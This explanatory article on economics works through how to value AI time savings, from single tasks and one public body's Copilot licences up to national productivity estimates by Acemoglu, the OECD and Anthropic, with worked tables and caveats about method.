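An average wage covers everything a person does at work, including the hardest parts. The management figures imply a wage of about $66 an hour. Suppose a manager asks Claude to tidy up her meeting notes, which would take an hour by hand. If an assistant on $22 an hour would have done it, the saving is $22. If the manager would have done it herself, the saving depends on what she does with the hour, and $66 may be reasonable. If a student asks Claude for the same thing, no manager's time is involved. A chat record often doesn't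 show which case applies.

Pricing a draft at an expert's rate overstates its value, because an expert delivers finished work. The average legal task in the study would have taken 1.8 hours and cost $119. If a lawyer then spends 45 minutes checking and correcting Claude's draft, at the same rate of about $66 an hour, her time costs $50 and the draft is worth $69. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison overstates the gain if Claude's work is worse than a professional's. It also notes that the comparison can understate the gain, because the wage doesn't cover the time spent hiring someone and explaining the job.

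The market price is a good measure when the firm would have bought the service without AI. A small firm that used to pay a translator $300 per brochure, and now pays an editor $100 to correct an AI translation, saves $200 per brochure.

### Earnings per minute as a measure of value

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI, and the rest each used one of 13 models. Participants received $15 for a task that met a minimum standard, plus a $15 bonus if expert graders gave it at least five points out of seven.

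| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pay per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | +81% |
| Pay per minute, including bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 | +146% |
| Average grade out of seven | 3.3 | 3.9 | +18% |

Merali describes the 146% as an increase in "overall economic value". The experiment is good evidence that AI made people faster and improved their grades, but the 146% depends on a pay scale that the researcher chose. A report graded five earned twice as much as one graded four, though no client had said it was worth double. For exactly the same work, the increase would have been roughly 200% with a $30 bonus and about 80% with no bonus.

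Basic pay per minute measures only speed, because pay per task was fixed, and averaging it across people gives the fastest workers a lot of weight. Suppose ten people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, earning 60 cents a minute. One of them then gets AI, pastes in its answer after three minutes and earns $5 a minute. Average pay per minute rises by 73%, but the ten people's total working time falls by only 9%. Merali's data may contain few such cases, but total time is a better measure for an employer who wants to know how many hours AI saves.

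Fixed pay also meant that workers in the experiment kept the whole gain from finishing sooner. In an ordinary market, clients who learned that a task now takes half as long would probably offer less for it. If they halved the price, the clients would get the gain instead, and workers' earnings per minute would stay the same even though the task took half the time.

### Double counting and missing costs

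The value of saved time and the value of what people do with it measure the same benefit, so they shouldn't be added together. Suppose the benefits officers use 50 saved hours to decide more claims, and the gain from those decisions is £1,200. Adding £1,500 for the time itself (50 hours at £30) would give £2,700 and count the benefit twice. Higher profits, higher wages and lower prices shouldn't be added either, because they are ways of sharing out a gain, as Mackie and colleagues explain for travel time.

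Costs are easy to forget because they often come from another budget. Suppose an employer buys 1,000 licences at £240 a year, and 600 people use them and save 45 hours each. Each user gets a day's training, and two specialists on £60,000 each oversee the tool.

| Cost | Per user | Per hour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, including the 400 unused ones | £400 | £8.89 |
| Training, 7.5 hours at £30 | £225 | £5.00 |
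| Oversight | £200 | £4.44 |
| Total in the first year | £825 | £18.33 |

If an hour is worth £30, the employer gains £11.67 on each hour saved. If it is worth £14.80, as in the benefits office, the employer loses £3.53 an hour in the first year and gains only £1.47 an hour after that, when there is no more training to pay for. The price chosen can therefore determine whether the tool looks worth buying.

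### What people would give up to keep AI

Another approach is to ask users for the smallest payment they would take to give up the tool, instead of pricing the hours it saves. Economists call this amount their willingness to accept. In principle, it includes benefits that time savings don't capture, such as better writing or less tedious work.

In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR found that the median participant would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For a freelancer, who keeps all the value she produces, giving up 29% of her income would make sense if she produced 29% less without AI. AI would then be multiplying the value of her work by 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4, the bottom of the 1.4 to 2 times range that participants reported when METR asked about value directly.

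METR considers the evidence weak for several reasons. Most participants are employees whose employers receive much of the value of their work, so their answers could be far below what the tools are worth. An AI model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. Answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. The question was also hypothetical. METR suggests taking AI away from some participants for a month, so that their answers have consequences, and asking employers what they would accept.

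A worker might also pay a lot to keep AI because her colleagues have it and she doesn't want to fall behind. Part of its value to her would disappear if everyone lost access at the same time.

Similar questions can produce a national estimate of consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American users a surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. They multiplied an average of $98 a month per user by roughly 82 million users. GDP leaves out most of the surplus from free products.

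An average of this kind can depend on a few very high answers. If nine people would give up AI for $20 a month and the tenth wants $800, the average is $98, which is far from every answer. People's answers also depend on whether they imagine losing one chatbot, which they could easily replace, or all of them. The surplus includes private uses as well as help with work, so it partly overlaps with the value of time saved at work. An analyst can report both figures but shouldn't add them.

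## A complete calculation for one organisation

Suppose the organisation in the opening example is a public body that has bought 1,000 Copilot licences and wants to know what they are worth. The usual multiplication gives £2.9 million a year. The table below replaces one input at a time and labels each as measured (from the body's own records), borrowed (from someone else's study or price list) or assumed (a judgement that no study settles).

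| Step | Central value | Type of input | Hours a year per licence | Total for 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 licences, 26 minutes a day, 225 days, £30 an hour | Licences measured, minutes borrowed, rest assumed | 97.5 | £2,925,000 |
| 1. Minutes | 12 a day | Borrowed | 45 | £1,350,000 |
| 2. Extra use | × 0.65 | Borrowed limits, assumed midpoint | 29.25 | £877,500 |
| 3. Undetected errors | −5 hours | Number of uses borrowed, rest assumed | 24.25 | £727,500 |
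| 4. Pass-through | × 50% | Assumed | 12.1 | £364,000 |
| 5. Price of an hour | £24 instead of £30 | Assumed | 12.1 | £291,000 |
| 6. First-year costs | −£433,000 | Licence price and course length borrowed, rest assumed | – | −£142,000 |

On these inputs, the tool loses money in its first year. But the organisation has measured only the number of licences and guessed the other inputs, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses.

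### Where the inputs come from

**Minutes.** The 12 minutes comes from HMRC's trial, which picked staff at random. Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20,000 people Copilot* provides a rough check by breaking down the cross-government trial by type of work. Tax workers reported saving 11 minutes a day, the least of any group, while the top six groups all reported at least 30. Staff in an organisation that does little tax work might therefore save more than 12 minutes.

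**Extra use.** The Copilot diary at the Department for Business and Trade gives limits for this step. Staff saved an average of 1.05 hours per task, weighted by how often they recorded each kind of task. That falls to 0.88 hours (84% of the average) after allowing for outputs nobody used, and to 0.46 hours (43%) if tasks that staff did only because they had Copilot count as a loss. The true percentage probably lies between these two, so the table uses a value about halfway.

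**Undetected errors.** Licence holders in the same pilot averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or about 250 a year. The table assumes that one action in a hundred leads to an extra error that nobody notices in time, and that each error takes two hours to deal with. That makes 2.5 errors and five hours a year. In the diary study, 22% of respondents had come across false information from Copilot, but that figure covers only errors that somebody spotted. Undetected errors would cancel out the 29.25 hours at stake if each took 11.7 hours to deal with.

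The 50% **pass-through** rate is a guess, because no study has measured it for a comparable public body. The 50% includes any useful extra tasks from step 2, which are already output. Deducting the time spent repairing errors before applying pass-through assumes that only half of that time comes out of useful work. If all of it does, the £291,000 falls to £231,000.

**The price of an hour.** An employee earning £36,000 costs £51,090 a year if the employer adds 29% for a pension and pays 15% National Insurance on earnings above £5,000. Over 225 days of 7.5 hours, that is just over £30 an hour. These figures are illustrative, and a real organisation should use its own payroll data. The table uses a lower price of £24 an hour, the value of extra work in the benefits office example.

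**Costs.** In December 2026, Microsoft listed Copilot in the UK at £23.10 per user per month, paid yearly and excluding VAT. A year's licences for 1,000 people would cost £277,200, though a large public buyer may negotiate a discount. According to Horton, HMRC makes staff take a 90-minute course before it switches on their licence. The table includes another two hours for practice, because staff in the business department's pilot found experimenting on their own more useful than formal sessions. At £30 an hour, those three and a half hours cost £105,000 for all 1,000 people. One person to run support costs another £51,000.

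The licence fee may not cover everything, because Microsoft bills by use for more advanced features, including Copilot Cowork and Autopilot, according to its *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation*. If staff start handing whole jobs to these features, both time savings and costs could rise. Microsoft also gives organisations with an eligible subscription a basic chatbot, Copilot Chat, at no additional cost, so those with Copilot Chat should count only what the paid version adds.

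### Low, central and high cases

The low case uses 2% of the working week, the bottom of the 2–3% range that Collab365 Spaces gives for HMRC's estimate. The high case uses 21 minutes, the cross-government average after counting inactive licence holders as saving no time. Costs are the same in all three cases.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Share left after extra use | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
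| Hours lost to undetected errors, per licence | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Pass-through | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Price of an hour | £18 | £24 | £30 |
| Value of extra work | £23,000 | £291,000 | £1,607,000 |
| After first-year costs | −£410,000 | −£142,000 | +£1,174,000 |

The high value is about 70 times the low one, although none of the inputs looks unreasonable. Minutes differ by a factor of 2.3 between the two cases, extra use by 1.9, pass-through by 3.2 and price by 1.7, which multiply to about 24. Errors account for the rest, because they use up two-thirds of the remaining hours in the low case and none in the high case.

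If each of the five inputs had a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as its low value or worse, and the inputs were unrelated, the chance of all five being that bad would be one in 100,000. Treating the high values the same way gives a rough range of £100,000 to £700,000, with about a one-in-ten chance of a result on either side of it. The inputs are probably related, though, which would make the true range wider. For example, a poorly trained team may save less time and also miss more errors.

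Changing one input at a time shows which is most worth measuring:

| Input changed | Value of extra work at its low setting | At its high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | £203,000 | £554,000 |
| Pass-through | £146,000 | £466,000 |
| Extra use | £183,000 | £399,000 |
| Price of an hour | £218,000 | £364,000 |
| Undetected errors | £231,000 | £351,000 |

Most Copilot evaluations have put their effort into the first row, but pass-through matters nearly as much.

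### The pass-through at which the tool pays

To cover its costs, the tool needs

break-even pass-through = cost per licence ÷ (hours left after errors × price of an hour)

In the central case that is £433 ÷ (24.25 × £24), or 74%. It falls to 56% after the first year, when there is no more training to pay for. In the high case it is 22%. In the low case the tool can't cover its costs even if staff turn every saved minute into work, because the saved hours are worth only £93,000 in total.

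The costs the body includes can determine whether the calculation shows a gain or a loss. Covering licences alone requires a pass-through of 48%, so a business case that left out training and support would show a gain of £14,000 in the central case instead of a loss of £142,000.

The body can also lower the break-even point by cancelling unused licences, which doesn't require anyone to work differently. About a fifth of licence holders in the cross-government trial were inactive in a typical month. If 200 of the body's licences are also inactive and save no time, cancelling them would cut costs by £55,000 a year. The break-even point after the first year would then be 47%, just below the assumed 50%.

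Microsoft advertises a much better return. Its price page cites a study it commissioned from Forrester Consulting, which projects savings of more than eight hours per user per month and a return on investment of over 100%. The study models a made-up organisation, using survey answers from 367 people with experience of Copilot and responses from 12 organisations. Eight hours a month is close to the 26 minutes a day in the opening example. At £30 an hour, that time would be worth £240, ten times the licence fee, but a return of 100% means benefits are only twice the costs. Unless the study's return is far above 100%, it must either value an hour at much less than £30 or include large costs besides the licence.

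### Deducting the same thing twice

A usage rate belongs in the calculation only if the starting figure describes people who use the tool. The 12 minutes comes from an HMRC average that was already adjusted for uneven use, so applying a usage rate would remove the non-users a second time. In the business department's pilot, an average of 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week. Multiplying the 12 minutes by 64% would give 7.7 minutes, reduce the value of the extra work from £291,000 to £165,000, and raise the first-year break-even pass-through to 131%. This mistake alone would lead the organisation to conclude that the tool could never pay for itself.

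Corrections cause a similar problem, because a properly measured saving already excludes the time spent correcting the draft. Step 3 of the table should include only errors that nobody corrected before handing over the work. If the body also deducted three minutes a day from HMRC's 12 for corrections that staff had already allowed for, its estimate of the value would fall by another £88,000.

Lijo made this mistake in an earlier proposal for a time-saving benchmark and has since withdrawn it. One of its measures subtracted a penalty for redoing failed work, although the recorded times already included that time. The result always equalled the true percentage of time saved minus the percentage of drafts with errors. A tool that saved 30% of the time, including all corrections, would have scored only 10% if 20% of its first drafts had errors.

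### When better work makes the figure too low

The table leaves out any improvement in the quality of the work. In the business department's observed tasks, emails took almost as long with Copilot as without it, but an assessor who didn't know who had used it scored the Copilot users' emails 4.7 out of five, against 3.5 for the others.

Suppose the body sends 300,000 letters a year and 20% of recipients phone to ask what the letter means. Copilot makes the letters clearer, and the share who phone falls to 15%, which means 15,000 fewer calls. At 12 minutes a call, call handlers get back 3,000 hours, all of which they can use because other callers are waiting. At £24 an hour, this time is worth £72,000. The recipients who no longer need to phone save 20 minutes each, or 5,000 hours in total, worth £50,000 at £10 an hour.

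The total is £122,000. It would reduce the first-year loss to £20,000 and turn a loss of £37,000 in later years into a gain of £85,000. None of it would show up if the letter writers estimated their own time savings, because each letter takes them as long as before.

These figures are all assumed, and the email scores come from a handful of people. Quality can also fall. In the same test, slides made with Copilot scored one out of five for quality, compared with two for slides made without it. An organisation that counts better letters as a benefit also has to check for worse slides. Call records from before and after the rollout, preferably from teams chosen at random to get the tool first, would be much better evidence than anyone's opinion of the letters.

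### Three results for three decisions

A single total would mix money the body can spend with time and comfort that it can't. It is more useful to report three lines:

| Line | Central case, per year | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash released | None, against £328,000 of new spending after the first year | How much to put in the budget |
| Capacity freed | 24,250 hours, of which about 12,100 become extra work | How much work to plan for, and whether to hire |
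| Value to staff and the public | £352,000, or £474,000 if letters become clearer | Whether the tool is worth public money |

The finance director needs the first line. The 24,250 hours equal the working time of 14 people, but they are spread across 1,000 people at about six and a half minutes a day each. To cover the £328,000, the organisation would have to leave about seven vacancies unfilled. That would use nearly all of the 12,100 usable hours, so the organisation would break even on cash and have almost no hours left for its backlog.

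Operations managers can use the second line to decide between the tool and more staff. Hiring people to supply 12,100 hours of work would cost about £364,000 a year, somewhat more than running the tool, so the tool is cheaper if the work has to be done. The tool still makes a loss in the central case because the extra work is worth only £24 an hour, which may not justify either expense.

The third line is for whoever decides whether taxpayers should fund the tool. It adds £61,000 of free time to the £291,000 of extra work, assuming that staff rest for half of the other 12,100 hours and value that time at £10 an hour. It should also mention benefits that have no price attached. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, though it had no measurements from before the trial. In the business department's pilot, a user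 with a hearing disability could relax more in meetings because Copilot made it easy to recall what people had said.

The three lines shouldn't be added together. If the body leaves posts unfilled, the hours spent covering for them no longer produce extra work, so the value in the third line falls as the cash in the first line rises.

### What a published estimate should disclose

Anyone who publishes a figure like the £2.9 million should give readers enough information to fill in the table:

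- Step 1, minutes: who estimated or timed the saving, and whether the average includes people who didn't use the tool.
- Step 2, extra use: how much of the work staff would have done without AI, and how the estimate values the rest.
- Step 3, undetected errors: whether anyone checked finished work from people with and without the tool, and whether the recorded time already includes corrections.
- Step 4, pass-through: the percentage used and the evidence for it. An estimate that doesn't mention pass-through has assumed 100%.
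- Step 5, the price of an hour: whether it is a wage, a full employment cost or the value of extra work, and who receives the benefit.
- Step 6, costs: how many licences they cover, and whether they include training, support and charges for use.
- All steps: which inputs the organisation measured, which it borrowed or assumed, and the total with low and high values as well as central ones.

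## Scaling task savings up to the whole economy

Nobody can do a calculation like that for every employer in a country. Economists who want a national figure usually start from a handful of experiments and multiply:

gain in total factor productivity = share of work exposed × share adopted × saving per task × labour share

Work is exposed if AI could make it substantially faster. The share adopted is the fraction of that work people do with AI by the end of the period, usually ten years. The saving per task is the fall in labour cost. The labour share is the part of a task's total cost that goes on pay rather than buildings and equipment.

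Suppose half of a country's work is exposed to AI, people use AI for a third of that work, AI saves 30% of the labour where it is used, and pay is 60% of costs. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 3%. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.3% a year.

The formula has no term for pass-through, extra use or undetected errors. It assumes that the freed hours go into work worth what it costs. This assumption is strong for one office in one year but more reasonable for a country over a decade, when people can change jobs and employers can reorganise.

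### Hulten's theorem and large changes

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises an economy's total output by the size of the gain times the activity's share of the economy, measured as its sales divided by GDP. If writing emails accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 1% more productive, output rises by 0.02%.

The share is enough because a few freed hours are worth about the same wherever people use them. This assumes that employers have already divided everyone's time so that the last hour spent on each activity is worth what it costs. An economist then doesn't need to trace where a few hours freed from email go. The result also requires competitive markets and a small change. If many hours are freed, people run out of uses that are as valuable as the current ones.

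An 80% cut in task time is too large to apply the theorem directly, so economists break the change into many tiny steps and add up the effects. Each 1% rise in speed adds 1% of the activity's share at that step. If the share stays at s throughout, speeding up the activity by a factor of β adds s × ln β, where ln is the natural logarithm.

For work that takes up 11% of labour time and becomes five times as fast, the sum is 0.11 × 1.61, or 0.177. That compounds to a 19% rise in output. The result changes a lot if the share moves as the work gets faster:

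| Elasticity of substitution | Share of time on the faster work afterwards | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people need all tasks in fixed proportions) | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| 1 (share stays the same) | 11% | 19% |
| 2 (people switch towards the faster work) | 38% | 44% |

Counting only the hours saved gives the top row. The middle row is twice as high because people who spend the same time on work that goes five times as fast do five times as much of it. About half of the gain in the middle row therefore depends on the economy having a use for five times as many memos, lesson plans and pull requests.

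An activity's share of the economy can shrink as its productivity rises. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) reports that total factor productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Multiplying 800% by 2.2% would give an increase in national output of 17.6%. Treating the productivity gain as a series of small steps and adding up their effects gives 4.8% with the starting share and 3.7% with the final one.

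Products that become easier to make get cheaper, so the industries making them can shrink as a share of spending even while they produce more. Later productivity gains in those industries then add less to overall growth, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest estimates, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation in his first draft runs as follows:

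1. About 20% of American work is exposed to AI.
2. Employers will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27%, the average result of an experiment in customer support (14%) and one in writing (40%).
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the tasks' cost, so their total cost falls by 15.4%.
5. Total factor productivity rises by 4.6% × 15.4%, or 0.71%, over the whole ten years.

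Acemoglu then lowered the figure to less than 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. AI may help less where good decisions depend on context and nobody can measure success objectively. The published version of the paper gives slightly lower figures, such as 0.66% instead of 0.71%.

Arnon (2025) disputes the first input. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group, used the same method but put the exposed share at 40%. Arnon and Acemoglu both relied on a study that sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. In the middle category, AI could do 50–90% of the work, but the study also gave that category a score of 0.5 for use in comparisons. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean 50% of the work and left out the whole category, since he counted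 only tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon includes the category and assumes AI could do 70% of the work. That correction alone would roughly double Acemoglu's result, to 1.4%.

Arnon kept the 23% figure, which is also open to doubt because it comes from research on computer vision. A firm may have to pay for a custom vision system before it saves anything, while a chatbot needs much less preparation.

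Another reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, objects that the estimate leaves out gains from AI improving work that machines already do and gains from new kinds of tasks. Acemoglu himself wrote that the effects of new tasks "can be potentially larger than cost savings in existing tasks".

Acemoglu's ten-year estimate now looks low. A gain of 0.71% in total factor productivity corresponds to roughly 1.2% in output per hour. In the first half of 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, American workers already reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all hours. These savings are self-reported, but even at a pass-through of 50% they would amount to 1.1%, with six of the ten years remaining.

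### The OECD's estimates

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use nearly the same method but do it industry by industry:

productivity gain in an industry = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms adopting

Filippucci and colleagues set the gain per task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. They don't multiply this gain by the labour share, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. If labour is 60% of costs, this choice alone makes their result 1.7 times as high as it would be under Acemoglu's method.

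For adoption, they look at how fast earlier technologies spread. Ten years after an easy-to-use version appeared, electricity had reached 23% of American firms, and computers and the internet about 40%. Two examples with round numbers for exposure come close to their results:

- With 35% of tasks exposed and 23% adoption, the gain is 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.23, or 2.4% over ten years.
- If extra software raises exposure to 50% and adoption reaches 40%, the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%.

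*Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. It uses a model of how industries buy from one another, so that Baumol's disease can lower the total.

Two later papers extend the method to other countries. One of them, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), adds a scenario in which AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and reaches about 60% of firms in the leading countries. In that scenario, annual labour productivity growth rises by up to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain. It rises by at most 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, because their finance and computing sectors are smaller and their firms are adopting AI more slowly.

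*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates gains of 0.1 to 1 point a year for OECD and G20 countries at a medium pace of adoption. It counts only future gains. It also accounts for trade, since a country can benefit from AI used abroad through cheaper imports. A country that relied on this would gain little, because its exporters would have to compete with foreign firms that use AI.

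The adoption figures are the weakest input. The OECD economists count firms that use AI regularly in core parts of the business. In 2024, about 4% of American firms did so, while 9% used AI at all. The economists then multiply the adoption rate by exposure, which overstates AI use because it assumes that each of those firms uses AI for every exposed task. But the measure leaves out people who use a chatbot at a firm that hasn't formally adopted one.

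### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's study of 100,000 Claude conversations, published in November 2025, estimated the time savings from records of use instead of taking them from experiments. To get from conversations to the whole US economy, Anthropic took these steps:

1. It matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation.
2. Claude estimated how much of their time people in each occupation spend on each task. Programmers, for example, spend 23% writing and maintaining code.
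3. For each task, Anthropic took the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as having no gain.
4. It weighted the results by each task's share of working time and each occupation's share of all wages.
5. It spread the total over ten years.

In METR's simplified calculation, tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages, and Claude cuts the time they take by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. The gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17% (17.7% before rounding). Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1.8% a year, about the rate at which American labour productivity has grown since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

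Anthropic multiplied by a labour share of 0.64 to get total factor productivity, which gives 1.1% a year. The three estimates can now go side by side:

| | Acemoglu, first draft | OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | About 35–50% (round numbers) | 11%, from observed use |
| Share adopted in ten years | 23% | 23–40% | 100% |
| Gain per task | 27% of labour cost | 30% | 80% of time, counted as 161% |
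| Total factor productivity, points a year | 0.07 | 0.25–0.6 | 1.1 |
| Labour productivity, points a year | About 0.1 | 0.4–0.9 | 1.8 |

Anthropic's figure for total factor productivity is about 16 times Acemoglu's. Wider use of AI accounts for a factor of 2.4 (11% of work compared with 4.6%). The larger gain per task accounts for a factor of six (1.61 compared with 0.27). Anthropic's 1.61 is ln 5, because a task that takes 80% less time is done five times as fast. The two figures therefore differ mostly because of how much time AI is estimated to save on a task, and Anthropic's 80% leaves out any work users do after they close the chat.

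The 1.8% calculation assumes everybody adopts AI within ten years, while the models and people's skill in using them stay as they were in 2025. Anthropic didn't present the figure as a forecast.

### The January 2026 revision

Two months later, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation for Anthropic with a million conversations, plus a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Both samples again gave 1.8 points a year. But the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, and they chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match only weakly confirms it. A cut-off of 15 would have given about 5 points. At that cut-off, the calculation applies the full speed-up to everyone in the country who does a task, even if the task appeared in only 15 of a million conversations.

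Multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on that task, to account for failures, lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for the chat service and 1.0 for business use.

This adjustment may be too small. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with AI, and the AI succeeds two times out of three. If the worker redoes the failed tasks by hand, the average time is 12 + 20, or 32 minutes, a speed-up of 1.9. Multiplying the logarithm of the original fivefold speed-up by the success rate, as Appel and colleagues do, gives a speed-up of 2.9. Using 1.9 would make the national figure about 0.7 points. Appel and colleagues' method makes sense if each task has several parts and people use AI only for the parts it can handle.

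The revision also drops the assumption that tasks keep their share of working time. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. The estimate falls from 1.8 to 0.7–0.9 points if the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in a job is 0.5, and rises to 2.2–2.6 points if it is 1.5.

Also accounting for AI's failures lowers the 0.7–0.9 range only slightly, to 0.6–0.8, because how well AI does the fast tasks matters less when slow tasks hold everything else back.

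Both ends of this range may be too low for the elasticities stated. The formula Appel and colleagues describe assumes that workers keep dividing their time between tasks in the same way, but people can usually rearrange their day. In a simplified economy where 11% of work becomes five times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 0.9 percentage points a year if nobody shifts time between tasks, and 1.3 if everyone shifts it sensibly.

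### Does a fast query mean a fast occupation?

METR's main criticism is that Anthropic's method applies the speed-up from one kind of work to a whole O*NET category. One category covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". A secretary who asks Claude to turn supplied notes into a memo may well get it five times faster, but the method applies that speed-up to all the time secretaries spend in the category, including tracking down a missing invoice or getting a manager to agree on the wording.

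Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on documents, and only two of them on memos that Claude can speed up fivefold. She saves 1.6 hours a week, but the method counts eight because it applies the speed-up to all ten hours. She might then write more memos and fewer invoices, so her time in the category stays at ten hours and the error doesn't show in the data. METR argues that if people can switch freely enough between tasks within a category, even an enormous speed-up on the observed queries could add almost no value.

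People also tend to bring Claude the work it does best, so the observed speed-ups are higher than average. METR notes that weighting by the old mix of tasks would normally understate the gain, but it expects the net result to be an overestimate.

The size of the problem is unknown because nobody has measured how much of the work in each category the observed queries represent. If they were typical of only a third of the work, the 1.8 points would fall to 0.6.

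The strongest reason to think the estimate is too low is that it assumes AI stays at its 2025 level. The best agent's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Appel and colleagues also found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier research, although part of that rise comes from pooling more data.

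Better models can raise the total by speeding up the same tasks further or by helping with new ones, and helping with new ones has the larger effect. Going from a fivefold to a tenfold speed-up on 11% of work raises the estimate from 1.8 to 2.5 points. Keeping the speed-up at fivefold but doubling the share of work to 22% raises it from 1.8 to 3.5 points.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The rows marked "Anthropic" come from the company's January revision, and the others are 0.11 × ln 5 recalculated with one input changed.

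| Assumption changed | Labour productivity, points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | Anthropic |
| Fivefold speed-up holds for a third of each category | 0.6 | Calculation |
| People redo failed tasks by hand | 0.7 | Calculation |
| AI halves task time instead of cutting it by 80% | 0.8 | Calculation |
| Tasks are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 | Anthropic |
| Half of the work gets AI within ten years | 0.9 | Calculation |
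| Half of the saved time becomes useful output | 0.9 | Calculation |
| Gains multiplied by success rates | 1.0–1.2 | Anthropic |
| Tasks are substitutes (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 | Anthropic |
| Tenfold speed-up | 2.5 | Calculation |
| AI speeds up twice as much work | 3.5 | Calculation |
| Rarely seen tasks count in full | About 5 | Anthropic |

Several of these can be true at once. If accounting for the success rate lowers the gain to 1.2 points a year, AI is used for half of the work, and half of the saved time becomes output, the result is 0.3 points a year. If AI also eventually speeds up twice as much work, the result is back to 0.6 points.

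### Levels, growth rates and whose hours

People often misquote these estimates by confusing the level of output with its growth rate. Arnon projects that AI will raise the level of American output in 2035 by 1.5% compared with what it would otherwise be. In the same projection, AI's addition to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then falls to less than 0.04 once most firms that can profit from AI have adopted it.

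If a $30 trillion economy becomes 1.5% larger, it produces an extra $450 billion a year. If a journalist reported this as 1.5 points of extra growth every year for ten years, the economy would instead end up 16% larger, which is an extra $4.8 trillion a year. Marginal Revolution's blog post on Acemoglu's paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned readers against making the same mistake with his 0.71% figure. Specialists can be unclear too, as when Appel and colleagues describe their result in one sentence as a 1.8-point increase "over the next decade" without saying they mean 1.8 points each year.

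It also isn't safe to add an estimate of AI's contribution to an official growth forecast. Filippucci and colleagues point out that such forecasts usually assume some continuing technical progress, which may already include part of that contribution.

Confusing labour productivity with total factor productivity changes a figure by a factor of about 1.6. When AI makes workers more productive, firms have a reason to buy more equipment for them, which raises output per hour further. In the long run, labour productivity growth roughly equals total factor productivity growth divided by the labour share. Anthropic's estimate uses this calculation to go from 1.1 to 1.8.

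Labour productivity and total factor productivity are easily confused, as a common benchmark shows. The OECD's G7 paper credits the computer and internet boom of the 1990s with adding 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 points to total factor productivity growth. In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, it compares this with the same 1 to 1.5 points, but describes them as total factor productivity. Measured as labour productivity, its AI estimate would be about 0.5 to 1.1 points, much closer to the earlier boom.

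The third confusion is between time savings among users and time savings across all workers. Only about 26.4% of American workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. The St. Louis Fed survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found savings of 5.4% among users and 1.4% across all workers, and a national estimate for that period should use the 1.4% figure.

The survey's more recent figure of 2.2% gives a rough check on the forecasts. If all the saved time became output, labour productivity in the first half of 2026 was 2.2% higher than it would have been without AI. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, or about 0.3 if only half the saved time became output. Both rates are below Anthropic's estimates that account for failures, and 0.6 is within the OECD's range.

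### Firm surveys and national accounts in 2026

Surveys of firms suggest a smaller effect so far. Filippucci and colleagues report that the share of businesses using AI grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. If use in core functions grew at the same rate, the share of American firms using AI in this way rose from 4% to about 6%. Their formula then implies a total gain to date of 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.06, or about 0.6%. They also cite research finding that many firms try AI but few get beyond a pilot.

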